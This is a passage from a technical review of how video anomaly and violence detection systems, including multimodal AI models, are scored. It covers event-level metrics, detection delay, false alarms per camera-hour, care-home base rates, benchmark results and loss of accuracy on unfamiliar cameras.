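The F1 score is closer to the lower of precision and sensitivity than to the higher, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. But it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A system with 90 per cent precision and 30 per cent sensitivity has an F1 of 0.45, the same as one with 30 per cent precision and 90 per cent sensitivity. In a care home, the first system would miss most falls, while the second would detect most of them but exhaust staff with false alarms.

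The equal-error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate equals the share of abnormal frames missed. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports an average of 0.349 for conventional detectors tested on the collection they were trained on, and 0.502, no better than guessing, on other collections. At 0.349, the software flags about a third of normal frames. Few operators would choose that threshold, because when nearly all footage is harmless, a usable alarm needs a false-positive rate far below its miss rate.

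### Frames, clips and events

The same alarms can look good or bad depending on the unit used to count them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera records ten minutes at ten frames a second, including a 40-second fight and a two-second fall. The software flags the last 36 seconds of the fight and misses the fall. It also flags six harmless moments of one second each. To count by clip, the tester cuts the footage into ten-second clips and treats a clip as flagged if any frame in it is flagged. The fight fills four clips, the fall lies inside a fifth, and the six harmless moments lie in six others.

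| | Frames | Clips | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really abnormal | 420 | 5 | 2 |
| Hits | 360 | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 86% | 40% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 11% | cannot be calculated |

The long fight contributes so many frames that the missed fall barely affects the frame count. The six brief errors also add few frames, but each could make someone rush to respond. The last cell is empty because there is no way to count fights that did not happen.

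Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Frames to Events*, found a similar gap with three conventional detectors that analyse people's movements as skeletons. They joined consecutive flagged frames into alarms and matched these to real events by temporal intersection over union (tIoU), which is the time the alarm and the event share divided by the total time either covers. On NWPUC, a set of campus recordings, the detectors had frame-level ROC-AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64. When a match required a tIoU of only 0.2, they caught 54 to 62 per cent of events, but only about one alarm in ten was correct. The gap was much smaller on ShanghaiTech, another set of campus recordings, where the best detector caught 91 per cent of events and 65 per cent of its alarms were correct.

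Flickering scores explain part of the difference, because they break one event into several alarms. But when Rashvand and colleagues smoothed the scores and discarded very short alarms, precision on NWPUC rose by no more than about one point, so most of the false alarms there must have had another cause.

Event scoring can reject a useful alarm. A five-second alarm at the start of a 60-second fight has a tIoU of 5 ÷ 60, or 0.08. Under the 0.2 rule, it counts as a false alarm and the fight counts as a miss, even though a guard would have had most of a minute to respond. For live alarms, a sensible rule would accept any alarm that begins soon after the event does.

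The clip is usually the natural unit for scoring multimodal models, and its length affects the score. Yao and colleagues labelled a clip abnormal if any of its frames was abnormal. With their best prompt, which named the events to look for, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 36 per cent of the abnormal one-second clips in ShanghaiTech and 53 per cent of the abnormal three-second clips. F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.64. The longer clips gave the model more context, but they can also raise the share of abnormal clips caught even if the model recognises no more of the event. A nine-second fight makes nine one-second clips or three three-second clips, so a model that recognises only the decisive punch catches one out of nine or one out of three.

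A "frame-level" score may describe a stretch of video rather than a single frame. On the large test sets, Dai and colleagues scored one frame in every 32 and copied the result to the rest of the interval.

### Detection delay

Delay is the time from the start of an event to the alarm. ROC-AUC and AP do not measure it, as Liu and colleagues showed by rearranging the scores of a detector called VadCLIP within each abnormal stretch of video. Putting the highest scores first would have made the alarm early and putting them last would have made it late, but ROC-AUC stayed at 0.900 and AP at 0.486 in both cases.

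Their replacement, latency-aware average precision (LaAP), gives each detection less credit the later it comes. If Δ is the share of the event that has already passed, the credit is:

credit = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(2Δ − 1)))

A detection a quarter of the way through gets 0.97, one at the halfway point 0.5, and one at the end almost nothing. VadCLIP's LaAP was 0.783 with the early scores and 0.675 with the late ones. The new measure also changed the ranking of detectors. MGFN had the lowest ROC-AUC of the ten detectors on UCF-Crime, but the highest LaAP of those trained only on labels for whole videos.

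LaAP measures delay as a fraction of the event, which works badly for some emergencies. An alarm halfway through the event scores 0.5, whether that is two seconds into a four-second assault or 30 minutes into an hour on the bathroom floor. LaAP also leaves out computing time, which was a median of 21 seconds per review in the bedroom prototype. For an operator, the number of seconds from the event to the alarm is more useful, if the tester also reports the slowest cases and the number of misses. Missed events have no delay to include in the median, so a system that catches only the most obvious falls can have a very short median delay.

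### False alarms per camera-hour

Dividing the number of false alarms by the hours of footage gives a figure that staff can judge:

false alarms per camera-hour = false alarms ÷ (cameras × hours watched)

Multiplying the number of false alarms per hour by 24 gives false alarms per camera-day. A percentage can sound much better than the same result expressed as alarms per hour or day. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020) tested conventional software for a worn motion sensor on real falls. The false-positive rate of 4.5 per cent meant more than five false alarms an hour, because the software made over a hundred decisions in that time.

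The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures false-alarm rates in ActEV, an official series of tests. According to NIST's *Activities Extended Video* page, the series covers both searches of old recordings and live alerts. Over 100 actors performed the activities at a training site, and most were ordinary, such as opening a car door or picking something up. ActEV is therefore more useful as a method for counting false alarms than as evidence of how well systems detect emergencies.

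The rules have changed over time, and the evaluation plan from NIST (2021) measures false alarms by duration, as the share of the time without an activity in which the software wrongly reports one. One of its main results is the share of activities missed when this figure is 0.02. That is about 29 minutes of false alarms a day for each activity, which could be one long alarm or more than 1,700 of one second each. These would be very different in live use. One of the plan's other rules suits live use well. If software runs slower than the video, NIST scores it as though it had stopped at that point and counts everything afterwards as missed. Many of the slower multimodal designs would do badly under this rule.

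NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) counts alarms instead of measuring their duration. Its main measure is the share of activities missed at 0.1 false alarms per minute of video, or 144 a day per camera for each of the 20 activities tested. That rate may be tolerable for someone searching recordings, which is what this round tests, but it would be unworkable on a ward. The 2024 rules also treat repeated alarms more strictly than the 2021 rules. If software reports one activity in five separate pieces, the 2024 rules count at most one as a hit and the rest as false alarms. The 2021 rules don't penalise the extra pieces as long as they fall within the activity and do not overlap.

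The number of false alarms per hour depends on what counts as an alarm. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* reports a median of 26,406 "false alarms" an hour for conventional detectors set to catch 90 per cent of abnormal frames in familiar collections. That figure counts every wrongly flagged frame separately, in video with 36,000 frames an hour. Any working system would merge these into far fewer alarms, but a detector that flags most frames would still be useless.

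The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless footage the tester chooses. Liu and colleagues took still images from abnormal UCF-Crime videos and used a video generator to make 100 harmless clips set in the same places. A conventional detector called PEL wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the normal footage in the original test set, but 56 per cent of the generated footage. Some of the increase could be a reaction to artificial video, but it suggests that the detector had partly learned what crime scenes look like, which the original test set could not have revealed.

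### A base-rate example: 30 rooms

The following example turns a false-positive rate into a day's work for a care home. All its figures are assumptions:

- The home has 30 monitored rooms.
- An event gate sends 240 clips per room per day to a multimodal model. This is ten an hour, close to the bedroom prototype's 9.8.
- Residents have 54 falls a year in all, and each fall produces one clip.
- The model's sensitivity is 90 per cent.
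- Its false-positive rate is 1 per cent of harmless clips, and each flagged clip raises one alarm.

The model reviews 30 × 240 = 7,200 clips a day. Nearly all are harmless, but it wrongly flags about 1% of them, which produces 72 false alarms a day, or one every 20 minutes. Falls occur about once a week, and the model detects about 49 of the 54 in a year. It also raises about 26,000 false alarms that year, so only about one alarm in 540 is correct.

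Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the model caught every fall, about one alarm in 490 would be correct. The false-positive rate matters far more, because it applies to millions of harmless clips:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 1 in 540 |
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 1 in 55 |
| 0.014% | 1 | 1 in 8 or 9 |
| 0.0018% | 0.13 | 1 in 2 |

The false-positive rate has to be 1 ÷ 7,200, or about 0.014 per cent, for the whole home to have one false alarm a day. Most alarms would still be false, but staff could probably cope with one unnecessary visit a day. They could not cope with 72 and might begin to ignore real alarms.

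The false alarms would not be spread evenly. A resident who drops heavily into an armchair several times a day might cause most of them, and so receive most of the unnecessary visits. An average for the building hides this, so test results should also include the false alarms for each room.

### What zero false alarms proves

A false-positive rate of 0.014 per cent is very hard to demonstrate, because a short test may well produce no false alarms even if the true rate is much higher. If false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate of λ an hour, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing none in T hours as e^(−λT). The upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5 per cent:

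e^(−λT) = 0.025, so λ = 3.69 ÷ T

Junca and Junca recorded 76 hours of ordinary living in their occupied bedroom. Gemini 3.8 Flash reviewed 395 clips and called none of them a fall. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate in that room is 3.69 ÷ 76 = 0.049 an hour, or 1.2 a day, though the true rate may be far lower. The same calculation per clip gives 3.69 ÷ 395, or 0.93 per cent. Even with no false alarms in 395 clips, the true false-positive rate could therefore be nearly the same as the one that produced 72 false alarms a day in the example.

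With so few events, one decision about what to include can change the result. Junca and Junca excluded an afternoon of testing in which the model classified one unstaged clip as a fall. Somebody had dropped behind the bed, stayed out of view for about ten seconds and come back on all fours. Counting that afternoon as ordinary living would give one false alarm in 80 hours and raise the upper bound to about 1.7 a day. Junca and Junca report both versions.

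The formula accounts only for chance and is valid only if the coming months resemble the test. A 76-hour test in one bedroom cannot show how the system will perform when a resident gets a dog or a different wheelchair. A low false-alarm rate also means little without the sensitivity, because a system that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every event.

### Counting missed events

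Because a missed event triggers no alert, the tester needs another way to find out about it. Watching all the footage is the most thorough method. In the 30-room example, that would mean watching 720 hours of video for each day of testing, and a fall would occur about once a week. Checking incident reports takes less work, but they omit falls that nobody noticed, such as when a resident gets up and doesn't mention it. The system may have missed the same falls, in which case the reports would make it look better than it is.

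Staged falls avoid the problem because everybody knows when they happened. But in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, a review of 22 articles, Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) warn that conventional fall detectors developed on simulated falls perform poorly when retested on real ones. Even with staged falls, sensitivity depends on which ones the tester includes. The bedroom prototype recognised 4 of the 9 falls that ended in view of the camera (44 per cent) but none of the 17 that ended out of view, which makes 4 of 26 overall (15 per cent). The first figure measures how well the model recognised falls that ended in view, while the second is closer to what a resident could expect from the alarm. Both are rough. With only nine falls, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 44 per cent runs from 14 to 79 per cent.

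People who watch the same footage do not always agree on what happened. Liu and colleagues had the abnormal test videos in three collections relabelled so that each had four independent sets of labels. Annotators mostly agreed on when an event began, but on UCF-Crime their end times typically varied by about six seconds, partly because some included the aftermath. They also judged at least 30 per cent of the videos labelled as stealing, shoplifting or burglary to be normal. A person taking a T-shirt from a shop may be a thief or an employee, and the footage often does not show which. When Liu and colleagues left out the three most disputed categories and averaged the scores over all four sets of labels, the detector with the highest ROC-AUC on UCF-Crime fell to third place.

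### Scoring written explanations

Multimodal models can also describe what a video shows, and researchers score these descriptions separately from the alarms. The oldest methods compare the model's description with a reference written in advance. BLEU counts the short word sequences shared by the two texts, and CIDEr does the same but gives more weight to unusual ones. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

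ROUGE-L can score a wrong description higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference is "Two men are fighting in a car park". The description "Two men are talking in a car park" would lead a guard to ignore the fight, but it scores 0.88 because it shares seven of the reference's eight words in the same order. "A brawl breaks out between two males near some vehicles" is correct but scores 0.11.

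Many researchers now have a language model grade the description instead. This handles synonyms, but the grading instructions often reward fluency, detail and coherent reasoning, and a description of the wrong event can have all three. *FineVAU* (Pereira, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method, FV-Score, which splits the reference into events, the people and objects involved, and the location. A language model then checks whether each item appears correctly in the description. People, objects and places earn 0 or 1, and events can also earn 0.5, for example when a fight is described as a heated discussion.

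To test the method, Pereira and colleagues asked eight experts to rank good, middling and poor descriptions of 60 videos. They then measured how closely each score followed the rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

| Score | Type | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Word overlap | −0.63 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.19 |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 0.47 |
| VAU-EVAL | Language model as judge | 0.53 |
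| FV-Score | Item-by-item check | 0.61 |

FV-Score's advantage is less secure than it looks in the table. It reaches 0.61 only when people and objects count double, a weighting that Pereira and colleagues chose using the same expert rankings. With equal weights it reaches 0.51, slightly below VAU-EVAL. The formula also adds up only the items in the reference, so it measures something like sensitivity but not precision. A model that correctly describes a fight but invents a knife loses no points, even though a false report of a knife could bring armed police.

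The separate scores are more useful than the total. Pereira and colleagues tested five open multimodal models with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On average, the models got 61 per cent of the location details right but only 12 per cent of the events, and they often described abnormal events as normal. An operator who saw that a description had the shop, the lighting and roughly the people right might reasonably also trust its account that nothing was wrong.

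## How well do multimodal models recognise violence and other abnormal acts in test footage?

Published results for multimodal models on violence and other abnormal acts vary widely. In one 2026 test, a small commercial model missed more than 95 per cent of the abnormal clips with most of the prompts that did not name the events. In another, an open model judged about 96 per cent of clips correctly. The two tests used different footage and set the models different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

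### Four public test sets

UCF-Crime holds 128 hours of surveillance video. Each training video has only one label for the whole video, while the labels for the test videos mark the abnormal frames. Of the four sets, it is the closest to what street and shop cameras record, although 140 of its 290 test videos contain an abnormal event, a much higher share than in ordinary footage.

XD-Violence is larger, with 4,754 videos lasting 217 hours, but looks much less like surveillance. It mixes camera footage with films and online videos, and covers fighting, shooting, riots, abuse, car accidents and explosions. Directors frame and edit violence so that the audience notices it, and Yao and colleagues warn that such cues can guide a model in ways that a fixed camera would not. The videos also have sound, which many surveillance cameras don't record. Some kinds of violence are scarce, with abuse the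 main label for only eight of the 800 test videos.

The XD-Violence labels largely match people's judgements of which videos a security operator would need to look at. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, had two people make that judgement for a sample of 120 test videos. One of them, a member of the research team, agreed with the labels on 95 of the 97 videos they felt able to decide, and the other agreed on all 48 they felt able to decide. The two exceptions were threatening scenes labelled normal. In one, men try to pull a girl out of a tree, and in the other, motorcyclists close in on a car. Neither person could decide about a video of a dead whale bursting, which is labelled as an explosion. Most of the sample was clear-cut, so this agreement is weak evidence about borderline cases.

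ShanghaiTech consists of 437 videos from 13 scenes, according to *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026). Its labels mark which frames, and even which pixels, are abnormal. The campus footage resembles live monitoring more than a film does, but the events are less serious. Borodin and colleagues left the set out of their test because it shows general anomalies in crowds rather than crimes. Researchers divide it into training and test videos in two ways, so two ShanghaiTech scores may not refer to the same footage.

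CHAD, the Charlotte Anomaly Dataset, has a higher resolution and frame rate than ShanghaiTech, and its labels also mark single frames. Two of Yao's co-authors helped create it. It is useful mainly for checking whether a sharper picture helps.

### The highest scores of 2026

Two systems from 2026 reach a ROC-AUC of almost 90 per cent on UCF-Crime. The one in *NOVA* (2026) needs no training but needs a list of the events to look for. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TargetVAU*, trained the other, which also identifies the person behaving abnormally and explains why. Leng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning*, left their multimodal model unchanged and gave it written rules that a second model had derived from labelled videos. *SphereVAD* (2026) gives results for ShanghaiTech with and without training. The table compares them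 with VadCLIP, a conventional detector from 2024.

| System | Preparation | UCF-Crime, ROC-AUC | XD-Violence, average precision | ShanghaiTech, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NOVA* | List of events, no training | 89.9% | 84.8% | – |
| *TargetVAU* | Training | 89.6% | 87.8% | – |
| Leng and colleagues | Rules learned from labelled videos | 86.6% | 74.1% | – |
| *SphereVAD* | No training | – | – | 86.1% |
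| *SphereVAD*, trained version | Training | – | – | 96.4% |
| VadCLIP (conventional) | Training | 88.0% | 84.5% | 97.8% |

Systems that need no training have improved quickly. LAVAD, a captioning system from 2024, scored 80.3 per cent on UCF-Crime and 62.0 on XD-Violence. Conventional detectors remain competitive. *Multi-Scale Latent Temporal Compression Attention and Video-Text Cross Attention Fusion* (2026) reports a detector with no large language model that beats all earlier methods in its comparison on both sets. Claims to the best score also go out of date quickly or overlook a rival. In October 2026, *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* claimed the highest ROC-AUC on XD-Violence for an untrained system, at 92.1 per cent, but NOVA had reached 95.1 a month earlier.

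These scores are weak evidence about a multimodal model's own judgement, because they depend heavily on other parts of the systems. TargetVAU contains a small network that scores every frame and picks out the ones the language model will examine. The frame scores in the table probably come from that network. NOVA compares frames with short texts and with the first frames of the same video, which it treats as normal. This works if the video starts quietly, but if it starts in the middle of a fight, the fight becomes part of the reference. NOVA also keeps verbs such as "running" out of its descriptions of normal scenes, which may be a poor choice for a playground, where running is normal.

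Retests can also give much lower figures than the original papers. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) retested several conventional detectors on UCF-Crime. RTFM's ROC-AUC fell from the published 84.3 per cent to 77.9, and MGFN's from 87.0 to 79.5. The visual features used in the retest may explain some of the drop, but the drop is larger than the gap between any two systems in the UCF-Crime column above. In the retest, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, was only about 0.2 for both detectors.

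### Yes or no on clips of one to three seconds

Yao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a yes-or-no test on ShanghaiTech and CHAD, which is close to the decision a live alarm has to make. They kept the clips short because an alarm should go off at the first blow of a fight. A person wrote one prompt and language models wrote twelve, in short, medium and long versions. They ran each prompt twice, once in general terms and once with the test set's own event types added.

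| Test set and prompt | Clip length | F1 | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, best prompt with event types | 3 s | 0.64 | 81% | 53% |
| ShanghaiTech, same prompt without them | 3 s | 0.09 | 100% | 4% |
| ShanghaiTech, best general prompt | 3 s | 0.29 | 82% | 18% |
| CHAD, best prompt with event types | 2 s | 0.48 | 90% | 34% |
| CHAD, same prompt without them | 2 s | 0.04 | 93% | 2% |
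| CHAD, best general prompt | 1 s | 0.27 | 93% | 16% |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.09 to 0.64, which compares one prompt with and without the event types. The gain over the best general prompt is smaller but still large, from 0.29 to 0.64. Without the event types, the winning prompt caught about 45 of every thousand abnormal clips and raised no false alarms. With them, it raised about 124 false alarms for every thousand abnormal clips and caught 533 of those clips, missing nearly half.

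Longer prompts did not reliably improve results. A medium-length prompt worked best on ShanghaiTech and a long one on CHAD. CHAD's sharper picture did not reliably help either, since the best score there was lower than on ShanghaiTech. Longer clips usually helped on ShanghaiTech but often gave slightly worse results on CHAD.

The precision of 81 per cent would fall in live use, where abnormal clips are much rarer. If there were a hundred times as many harmless clips for each abnormal one as in the test footage, and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 4 per cent.

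The results also apply to only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged every clip. The paper's tables have rows named after versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, but those models only wrote the prompts. Yao and colleagues obscure this when they describe the 0.64 as achieved "by GPT". Flash Lite was a small, cheap model even when they tested it, so a poor result from it is weak evidence against larger models.

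The list of event types also helped the model, because it came from the papers that introduced the test sets and so described what the labels covered. An operator can list fights and thefts in advance, but not every event that will matter. The figures obtained with the list are therefore probably optimistic for open-ended monitoring, and fairer for a camera used to detect a few known events.

### The bias towards "normal"

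With general prompts, the model almost always answered "normal", which Yao and colleagues call a "conservative bias". Because naming the events in the prompt helped so much, they argue that the model could detect them but could not determine which ones counted as abnormal. Some of the misses may also come from differences of definition, since test sets label some harmless acts abnormal and a model cannot infer which ones from a general prompt.

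Leng and colleagues found something similar with another model, InternVL3.5-8B, on XD-Violence. Without guidance, its average precision was 60 per cent. Rules written by people raised this to 68, and rules learned from only 100 labelled videos raised it to 73. One learned rule required signs of aggressive contact before the model called a scene a fight. The model's weights did not change, so it must have been able to extract more from the footage than its first answers showed.

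*TrajMind* (2026) ran a more direct test, although it used plots of how groups move instead of camera footage. Models had to classify each plot as normal or as one of two anomalies. A model with seven billion parameters nearly always chose "normal". Models with eight billion and 235 billion recognised both anomalies but almost never chose "normal". When "normal" was removed from the options, the more capable models told the two anomalies apart at least 98 per cent of the time. Those models could evidently distinguish the patterns but put the boundary of "normal" in the wrong place, and the 235-billion-parameter model did no better at this than the much smaller one.

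Models can also be biased towards flagging video as abnormal. In Borodin and colleagues' test, Google's small Gemma-3-4B caught 98 per cent of the abnormal UCF-Crime videos when the prompt defined the task, but it also flagged about 69 per cent of the harmless ones, a figure calculated from the published precision and accuracy. Anyone installing such a system therefore needs to measure whether their particular model and prompt tend to flag too much or too little.

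Prompt wording can also cause false denials of danger. Mokhtari and colleagues prompted a video-description model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they were visible. It ended 91 per cent of its descriptions with a statement that none were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. With a neutral prompt, only 6 per cent of descriptions contained such a denial. If a second model then classifies the footage from the description, the denial might cause it to disregard the gun.

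### Small adapted models against untrained systems

Borodin and colleagues instead asked whether an entire UCF-Crime video contained anything abnormal. They call each video a clip, although the videos last about four minutes on average. They tested six open models with two to eight billion parameters on the videos without sound, and tested the three smallest both before and after fine-tuning. For comparison, they also ran LAVAD, VERA and the conventional detector PEL4VAD.

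The table shows the adapted model the researchers chose for this comparison and the best unadapted model. The false-positive rates are calculated from the other published figures.

| System | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, adapted | 91% | 86% | 98% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not adapted | 90% | 87% | 94% | 6.5% |
| PEL4VAD (conventional) | 87% | 89% | 85% | 15% |
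| LAVAD | 77% | 76% | 77% | 21% |
| VERA | 64% | 98% | 58% | 67% |

Adaptation clearly helped the smallest models, but Borodin and colleagues' results do not support their claim that it is essential. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was almost as accurate without it, using a two-sentence prompt that asked for a 1 if the video showed "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior". Asking a somewhat larger model a plain question may therefore be an alternative to 40 hours of training.

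Borodin and colleagues write that they tested every system on the same 290 videos, but the published percentages for the adapted model fit a total of only 252, of which 112 were harmless. Those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit a total of 198. The percentages for LAVAD, VERA and PEL4VAD do fit 290, with 150 harmless videos. The adapted model's false-positive rate would therefore be based on two false alarms in 112 harmless videos, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 6 per cent. Including the other 38 harmless videos might have raised or lowered the measured rate.

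Even a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent would be a burden in live use. A camera produces about 360 four-minute videos a day, so it would raise roughly six false alarms a day.

The adapted model took 2.8 seconds per video. The delays published for the three comparison systems exactly match those of three other models in the paper, which suggests a copying error, so they cannot show which system is fastest. Processing time is a small part of the delay because the model judges a video only after it ends. An assault in the first minute may have been over for three minutes by then.

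### Ranking frames and raising alarms

VERA has a ROC-AUC of about 87 per cent on UCF-Crime frames, yet it flagged 100 of 150 harmless videos in Borodin and colleagues' test. Both results are possible because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a system gives every harmless frame 0.6 and every abnormal frame 0.9, its ROC-AUC is perfect, but it flags every frame at an alarm threshold of 0.5, the value Borodin and colleagues used. A higher threshold might have improved VERA's results a good deal, but choosing one requires labelled footage.

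There is a second reason why a high ROC-AUC can accompany poor alarms. As the within-video scores for specialised detectors showed, pooling all the test videos mostly compares frames from different places. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, worked out how much this matters:

pooled ROC-AUC = w × (ROC-AUC within videos) + (1 − w) × (ROC-AUC between videos)

Here w is the share of frame pairs in which both frames come from the same video. It is 0.39 per cent on UCF-Crime and 0.07 per cent on XD-Violence. If a system went from guessing the right moment within each UCF-Crime video to always finding it, and nothing else changed, its pooled score would rise by only 0.2 points.

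Song and Lee then trained simple classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score, so they cannot locate an event within it. The best of these reached a pooled ROC-AUC of 81.4 per cent on UCF-Crime, slightly above LAVAD's 80.3. On ShanghaiTech the best reached 97.2, close to VadCLIP's 97.8. LAVAD scored only 62 per cent within UCF-Crime videos, where guessing gives 50. When Song and Lee replaced all its scores in each video with that video's average, its pooled score fell only slightly, to 79.7. A high pooled score can therefore mean little more than that a system separates videos containing violence from videos without it.

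But untrained models can also decide well, so the difference between ranking and deciding does not explain everything. Mokhtari and colleagues gave an open audio-visual model from the Qwen family the soundtrack and one frame per second from each of 799 XD-Violence test videos. They listed the six kinds of violence in the prompt and asked whether an operator needed to look. The model's F1 was 0.968, or about 32 wrong answers. Flagging every video would have given an F1 of 0.77, since most of them are violent.

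A second arrangement did equally well, with an F1 of 0.967, but took about three times as much processing time. Separate programs described the pictures, detected objects, tagged sounds and transcribed speech, and Gemma 4 12B, an open language model from Google, read all their notes in chronological order. When the same model had to search the notes with tools, F1 fell to 0.935. It sometimes stopped before reaching the violence, and sometimes read the decisive evidence but still classified the video as non-violent. Removing the sound tags lowered F1 by only 0.012 on videos with speech or other sounds, so the system might lose little accuracy on a silent camera.

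These results look far better than the 0.64 that Yao and colleagues obtained, but several differences could explain the gap. Mokhtari and colleagues gave the Qwen model the whole video instead of three seconds and had it look for six serious kinds of event, often staged for an audience. The models also differed. Neither test separates the effects of these differences. Yao and colleagues' result is more relevant to raising an alarm within seconds, because their clips were that short. Mokhtari and colleagues' test is closer to sorting recordings afterwards, although most of its footage did not come from surveillance cameras.

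The Qwen model was much worse at locating violence within a video. In videos it correctly flagged, only 65 per cent of the seconds it marked as violent fell within the labelled violence, and they covered 56 per cent of the violent time. Adding time labels to the input raised this coverage to 80 per cent, but the share of marked seconds that fell within the labelled violence dropped to 55 per cent. Frame-level average precision was low, at 0.52 without the time labels and 0.57 with them, partly because the model gave each video a single score.

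Larger models might improve on these results. Yao, Borodin, Mokhtari and their respective colleagues tested small or open models, so this work doesn't show how well the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would recognise violence on a surveillance camera. But when Mokhtari and colleagues replaced Gemma 4 12B with an open model of 35 billion parameters, F1 for reading the notes in one pass was practically unchanged at 0.962.

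## Do test scores hold on a camera the system has not seen before?

Most published scores come from test footage that resembles the training footage, often from the same camera. A buyer's camera will have a different height, background and lighting. These differences could reduce accuracy most for conventional detectors that learn what is normal in one place.

### One scene's normality in another scene

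*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, a June 2026 audit by Mohammadreza Rashidi, measures this loss for conventional detectors. Rashidi used four public collections whose training footage shows only normal activity: Ped1 and Ped2 (the UCSD walkway recordings), Avenue (from a campus) and ShanghaiTech. Four image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, turned each frame into a list of numbers. The encoders were "frozen", meaning they received no further training after download. Each detector's only reference for normal activity was the encoded training frames from one collection.

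To score a test frame, the detector finds the five most similar normal frames and computes:

score = 1 − mean cosine similarity to those five frames

Rashidi ran all four encoders on every pairing of training and test footage from four collections, for a total of 64 evaluations. The training and test footage came from the same collection in 16 evaluations and from different collections in the other 48.

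| Encoder | ROC-AUC, same collection | ROC-AUC, other collections | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.490 | 0.235 |
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.495 | 0.211 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.698 | 0.501 | 0.197 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.511 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.704 | 0.499 | 0.205 |

On other collections, the detectors performed at about chance level on average. DINOv2 had the highest score on its home collection and lost the most elsewhere, and Rashidi concludes that an encoder which captures a scene in fine detail has "learned the camera, not the concept of anomaly". A simpler explanation is that all four encoders fell to within about 0.01 of 0.5, so the one that started highest had to fall furthest. Encoders with higher home scores did no better on other collections. They scored slightly lower, but a spread of 0.02 among four encoders is weak evidence of a trade-off.

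Scores also varied widely around the average. With normal footage from ShanghaiTech, DINOv2 scored 0.714 on Ped2, higher than on ShanghaiTech itself. With normal footage from Ped2, CLIP scored 0.340 on ShanghaiTech, so it usually ranked harmless frames as more suspicious than abnormal ones. ShanghaiTech covers 13 scenes, and the score may mostly have reflected how closely each scene resembled the Ped2 walkway. An operator could not know in advance whether a model would do well or badly on a new camera.

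Rashidi also tried a second scoring method on three of the collections, leaving out ShanghaiTech. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the normal frames and measures how far a test frame lies from its centre. Its mean ROC-AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.497, and the original method's fell from 0.707 to 0.505 on the same three collections, so the distance formula did not cause the drop. But both methods used the same encoded still frames, so detectors that learn from movement or are trained end to end might do better.

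*Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* suggests that training on one dataset does not help much on another. Its conventional detector did better than the others it was compared with, but scored only 56.1 per cent on UCF-Crime after training on ShanghaiTech, and 55.9 per cent on ShanghaiTech after training on UCF-Crime. Its average precision on UCF-Crime was 10 per cent, compared with about 7.5 per cent for random scores. Trained fall detectors have also failed in a real home.

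Rashidi's audit is harsh in one respect, because it tested performance without first recording ordinary footage from the new camera, a step that anyone installing this kind of detector would normally take. An operator who does so can hope for a result closer to the home score, though 0.70 is still modest.

### An alarm that is nearly always on

Across all 64 evaluations in the audit, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour at the threshold that catches 90 per cent of abnormal frames. Each false alarm is again a single frame, so at ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the detector flagged 89 per cent of frames. A detector with random scores would flag 90 per cent of frames at that threshold, or 32,400 an hour, which is about the same as the median of 32,456 on unfamiliar collections.

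Merging consecutive flagged frames into single alerts would greatly lower the count. Even if the flags fell at random, they would form only about 36,000 × 0.887 × 0.113 = 3,600 unbroken runs. Neighbouring frames in real video look alike, so the runs would be longer and fewer, perhaps a handful an hour. The headline figure is therefore at least nine times too high as a count of alerts, and probably much more.

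Grouping does not shorten the time the alarm is on. On an unfamiliar camera, the alarm would be on for about 53 minutes of every hour and would be no more likely to be on during an incident than at any other time. The operator could raise the threshold, but when the ranking is no better than chance, this removes hits and false alarms in about the same proportion. On a familiar camera, the alarm would still be on for 44 minutes an hour. A higher threshold might help there, because a guard needs only one flagged moment in a fight, not 90 per cent of its frames.

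### Multimodal models on an unfamiliar street

Rashidi did not test multimodal models. Most multimodal models need no footage from the site, so they have no old background to confuse with a new one, but they also lack information about what usually happens in front of the camera. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran four such systems on StreetScene, a collection of video from a single camera above a street, and compared the results with the published scores on UCF-Crime.

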